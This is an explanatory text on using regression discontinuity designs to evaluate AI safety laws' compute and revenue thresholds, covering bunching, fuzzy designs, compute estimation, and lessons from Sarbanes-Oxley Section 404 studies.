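The difference in averages is too high because the firms above the cutoff are larger. With a bandwidth of h, they are larger by h on average, which adds 2 points to the estimate for every $100 million of bandwidth. Fitting a line on each side of the cutoff removes this bias but doubles the margin of error, because the analyst has to estimate each line's value at the edge of its data.

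The fitted lines give the right estimate at both bandwidths only because scores rise linearly with size. If the relationship curved, fitting straight lines over a wide bandwidth could make the curve look like a jump at the threshold. Analysts usually choose the bandwidth that minimizes the estimate's expected squared error, then check whether the result holds at a narrower and a wider one.

This comparison doesn't require a baseline, but having one provides a good check, because scores from before the policy shouldn't jump at the cutoff. Without a baseline, the analyst can at least check whether fixed characteristics, such as a firm's age, jump there.

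### Bunching below the cutoff

Continuity can fail if firms control which side of the cutoff they fall on. Suppose 20 firms would naturally be just below the cutoff and 20 just above it, and both groups would average 50 points without the policy. Ten of the firms above hold their revenue down to escape the policy, and these ten average 44. The ten that remain above would average 56 without the policy and average 66 with it. The 30 firms now below the cutoff average 48. The estimated effect is 66 − 48 = 18 points, but the policy raised scores by only 10.

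An evaluator can test for this by counting the firms on each side of the threshold. If no firm had manipulated its size, the 40 firms should have split roughly evenly, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 only about once in 450 times. Clustering on one side of a threshold is called bunching.

The test needs a reasonable number of firms. With five firms near the cutoff, even a split of five to none would give a p-value of 0.06. The test can also miss manipulation that runs in both directions, for instance if some developers stayed below the cutoff to avoid duties while others pushed above it to look like leaders in the field.

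### The cutoffs in AI laws

The main AI laws use cutoffs for revenue and for training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, uses both. The compute cutoff determines who counts as a frontier developer, and the revenue cutoff determines which frontier developers are "large" and have additional duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), smaller frontier developers must still publish a transparency report for each model that includes the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions.

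| Law | Cutoff | Main duties that begin above it | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, secure the model | Presumption |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents | Fixed |
| California, SB 53 | $500 million in revenue, for frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and review it yearly, assess catastrophic risks | Fixed |
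| New York, RAISE Act | The same two | For large developers, a safety framework and a disclosure statement filed with the state | Fixed |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same two | For large developers, a safety framework, summaries of risks from internal use of models and, from 2028, annual audits | Fixed |

New York's cutoffs changed before its law took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the original version covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the agreement to replace the cost cutoff with one of $500 million in revenue. A developer that had kept its costs just under $100 million to avoid the law would have gained nothing by it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)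 notes that Illinois then adopted thresholds close to those in New York and California.

The American cutoffs are fixed rules, so a developer cannot escape them by showing that its model is harmless. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but the provider can argue that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the cutoff as posing one. Crossing the EU cutoff therefore raises the probability that a model comes under the duties, but not from zero to one.

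Analysts handle this with a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity, which divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in coverage:

effect = jump in average outcome / jump in share covered

If the duties applied to 10% of models just below the threshold and 90% of those just above it, and safety scores jumped by 8 points at the threshold, the effect of the duties would be 8 / (0.9 − 0.1) = 10 points. This is the effect on models whose coverage depends on which side of the threshold they are on.

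The formula assumes that crossing the threshold affects safety only through the duties, and that crossing never removes a model from coverage. The first assumption is questionable because a provider might run new safety tests to argue that the duties shouldn't apply, and those tests could improve the model even if the argument succeeded.

### Too few models near the cutoffs

No published study appears to have used any of these cutoffs to estimate the effect of an AI safety law, partly because there are few models to compare. In a 2025 count, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. Developers have released more since then, but a regression discontinuity needs models just above and just below the threshold, and a model trained with 10²⁶ operations is at ten times the EU's.

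Even if all 33 models were close enough to the threshold to use, and another 33 were just below it, the gap between the fitted lines would have a margin of error of about 14 points, assuming scores vary as much as in the example above. Reducing the margin to 10 points would require about 70 models on each side.

The 33 models also aren't independent, because one company often owns several of them. If they came from 11 companies with three models each, and scores within a company had a correlation of 0.8, they would provide only as much information as 33 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 13, independent models. If the models below the threshold followed the same pattern, the margin of error would grow to 23 points.

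The 10²⁶ threshold has fewer models still, and sources disagree about how many. The Mondaq article mentioned earlier counted a handful of models above it by July 2026. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* claims that no current model meets the threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. The gap can't be that large, since training Meta's Llama 3.1 had already taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024, more than a third of the threshold.

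The revenue cutoff is even less promising. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Each of these, or its parent company, has revenue many times larger than $500 million. Comparing them with frontier developers below $500 million would be an ordinary comparison of large and small companies, with all the selection problems described earlier.

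The EU's threshold may become more useful as computing gets cheaper and more developers can afford to train models near 10²⁵ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects how model releases will be distributed by training compute through 2028, then counts those above each threshold. An evaluator could use the same distribution to estimate how many models will fall within, say, a factor of two of the EU's threshold.

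### Estimated compute

Outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute. For most language models, a common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure Meta reported. Many developers disclose neither number for their leading models, so estimates for those models rely on indirect evidence and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

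An error of that size is enough to invalidate the design. If a fifth of the models on each side of the estimated line belong on the other, the averages in the earlier example become 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58 above and 52 below, and the apparent effect falls from 10 points to 6. Comparing only models closer to the line makes the problem worse, because a model with estimated compute of 1.01 × 10²⁵ is hardly more likely to be above the legal line than one estimated at 0.99 × 10²⁵. The jump at the cutoff therefore disappears, even in a very large sample.

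The way models are found can also introduce bias. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to identify models that might exceed 10²⁵ operations. For image and video models, which have fewer standard benchmarks, it used user preferences. The list may therefore miss models that used a lot of compute but performed badly. If safety scores are related to performance, the listed models just above the threshold will not be representative of all models there.

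Regulators could solve much of this by collecting exact figures for models both above and below the cutoff, but developers have little reason to volunteer figures for models below it.

### Developers' control over compute

A developer can choose to stop training a model before it reaches a legal threshold. It can also get more capability from the same initial training through post-training, which includes fine-tuning the model on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and learns from feedback. Both count toward California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), but inference, the computing a model uses to answer a question, does not. A developer could therefore stay below the threshold by training a smaller model and letting it work longer on each answer, and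 that model could be as capable as one above the threshold.

Low compute alone doesn't show that a company is avoiding regulation. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI got better results by putting more effort into post-training a smaller model. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, so the law is unlikely to explain a decision that OpenAI must have made months earlier.

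Bunching of models just below a legal threshold would be stronger evidence of avoidance if it began only after legislators proposed the threshold. The evaluator could also check for bunching below amounts of compute that have no legal significance, such as 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If models bunch there too, the cause is probably something else, such as the size of computing clusters or how developers round their estimates.

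### Shared safeguards and overlapping duties

If a law led a company to improve its testing for all its models and this raised every model's score from 50 to 60, comparing models on either side of the threshold would give an estimated effect of zero instead of 10 points. An evaluator could instead compare developers whose models are all below the threshold with developers whose models are all above it, but hardly any frontier developer has models only above it.

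Several duties also begin at the $500 million revenue threshold. Even with hundreds of firms near it, an evaluator could estimate only the combined effect of California's safety framework requirement and its other duties for large developers. From January 2027, New York's and Illinois's duties will begin at the same threshold, so any jump in outcomes there will combine the effects of all three laws.

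The different start dates could help separate them. If the jump in scores at the revenue line were 8 points in 2027 and 11 in 2028, the extra 3 points would estimate the effect of the Illinois audits, provided the jump would have stayed at 8 points without them. This is a difference-in-differences design with the 2027 jump as its baseline.

### Internal-control audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

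The closest well-documented case comes from American accounting regulation. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company's managers to assess its internal controls (the procedures that keep its accounts accurate) and an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) phased in these duties by company size. Companies with at least $75 million in public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) started complying in 2004. The SEC repeatedly extended the deadline for smaller companies.

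Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this cutoff to estimate the rule's effects. He found that the rule made companies report their earnings more conservatively but imposed real costs and, on balance, lowered the market value of small firms. A 2007 draft gives figures for companies just above and just below the cutoff. Its abstract, reprinted in Sequence Inc.'s *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2007), reports that the rule raised average annual audit fees from $370,700 to $882,300 and reduced discretionary accruals by $8.8 million. Discretionary accruals are the accounting adjustments that give managers the most freedom to change reported profits.

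Foreign companies with less than $700 million in public float could delay the auditor's attestation but not the managers' own assessment. The jump at $700 million therefore reflects only the attestation, while the jump at $75 million for American companies reflects both duties. The state AI laws have no second cutoff that would separate the effects of their duties in this way.

The meaning of the $75 million cutoff also changed in 2007, when the SEC extended the managers' assessment to smaller companies. From then on, the cutoff separated companies with the attestation from those without it. The SEC's *Amendments to the Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2019) describes this division of duties.

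Jenny McCallen and three colleagues used a fuzzy design to study companies with between $25 million and $125 million in public float over a longer period, from 2004 to 2015. According to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, companies that had to comply had 50% higher audit fees and 25% higher general and administrative expenses, but they found no evidence of more reliable financial statements. The audit fee figure isn't directly comparable with the 138% rise in Iliev's draft, which covered the start of the rule, when companies had to set up their controls and qualified auditors were scarce.

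The bandwidth was so wide that the largest companies in the sample had five times the float of the smallest. If larger companies pay higher fees for other reasons, the estimate depends on how well the analysis adjusts for size.

### Companies that stayed small

Companies had some control over their public float. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman's *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009) found that the exemption gave some of them a reason to keep it below $75 million. A 2008 draft by Gao and colleagues details the evidence.

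They compared exempt companies with covered ones whose total market value was at most $150 million. The covered companies had little to gain from dropping below $75 million, because leaving the covered group was much harder than staying out of it. Until December 2005, a company could leave only if its revenue and public float had both been under $25 million for two years in a row.

Exempt companies were more likely to be small the following year even without the rule, so Gao and colleagues subtracted the difference between similar groups from 1999 to 2001, before the rule existed. Their sample had 6,946 annual observations across both periods. The rule appeared to raise exempt companies' chance of staying below $75 million by 8.5 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 77% in the sample. These companies also invested less and paid more cash to shareholders. In the quarter ending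 on the day their float was officially measured, they announced more bad news and reported lower earnings.

*A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* (Nondorf, Singer and You) also found that companies near the threshold temporarily reduced their market value in the quarters used to determine whether they had to comply.

This behavior can distort a regression discontinuity even if it never changes which side of the threshold a company is on. Suppose exempt companies cut their investment by $4 million to stay below the threshold, and the rule has no effect on investment at covered companies. Covered companies would then invest $4 million more than exempt ones, and an evaluator might conclude that the rule encouraged investment. An AI developer that canceled a large training run to stay below a threshold would cause the same error in a study of AI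 capabilities.

The draft of Iliev's study dealt with manipulation by using an instrumental variable, which predicts whether a company had to comply but which the company could not have manipulated in response to the rule. A company's size before anyone knew about the cutoff can serve as one. AI evaluators could likewise use developers' revenue from before a law was proposed. This requires older data on size, but not on safety.

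Manipulation was probably not widespread enough to make the cutoff useless. *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* (2016) collected about 161,000 annual observations of public float from company filings and found statistically significant but modest bunching below $75 million, mostly before 2010. The modest bunching alone doesn't show that compliance was cheap, because companies may also have found it costly to keep their float down.

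The rule also raised audit fees at exempt companies below the cutoff by increasing demand for audits, according to a study by Michael Ettredge and colleagues described in KU School of Business' *Sarbanes-Oxley increased audit costs even for firms not under the regulation*. The jump in fees at the cutoff therefore understates the rule's effect on fees at covered companies.

### What carries over to AI laws

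The Illinois audits could have a similar side effect. Few organizations can audit a frontier AI developer, so demand from developers that must be audited may raise the price for those that buy audits voluntarily. If smaller developers then bought fewer outside tests, comparing them with large developers could overstate how much the audits improved safety at the large ones.

How a law measures a company's size affects how easily the company can manipulate the measure. Companies could depress their public float on the single day it is measured. SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue of a developer and its affiliates, which is harder to reduce temporarily. Developers have more control over training compute because they can plan a run to end below the threshold, but they can't undo the computation once a run has crossed it.

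The accounting case carries over to frontier AI except for the number of firms. Gao and colleagues had post-rule data on 1,291 companies, all of which had to report their public float. A frontier AI study would have a few dozen models and perhaps eight companies, too few to reliably detect a moderate effect or bunching.

A regression discontinuity would be more practical for AI laws that cover many ordinary businesses. If a state required audits of hiring software only at companies with more than 100 employees, thousands of employers might be near the cutoff, and payroll records would show which side each was on. The evaluator would still have to check whether employers had stopped hiring at 100.
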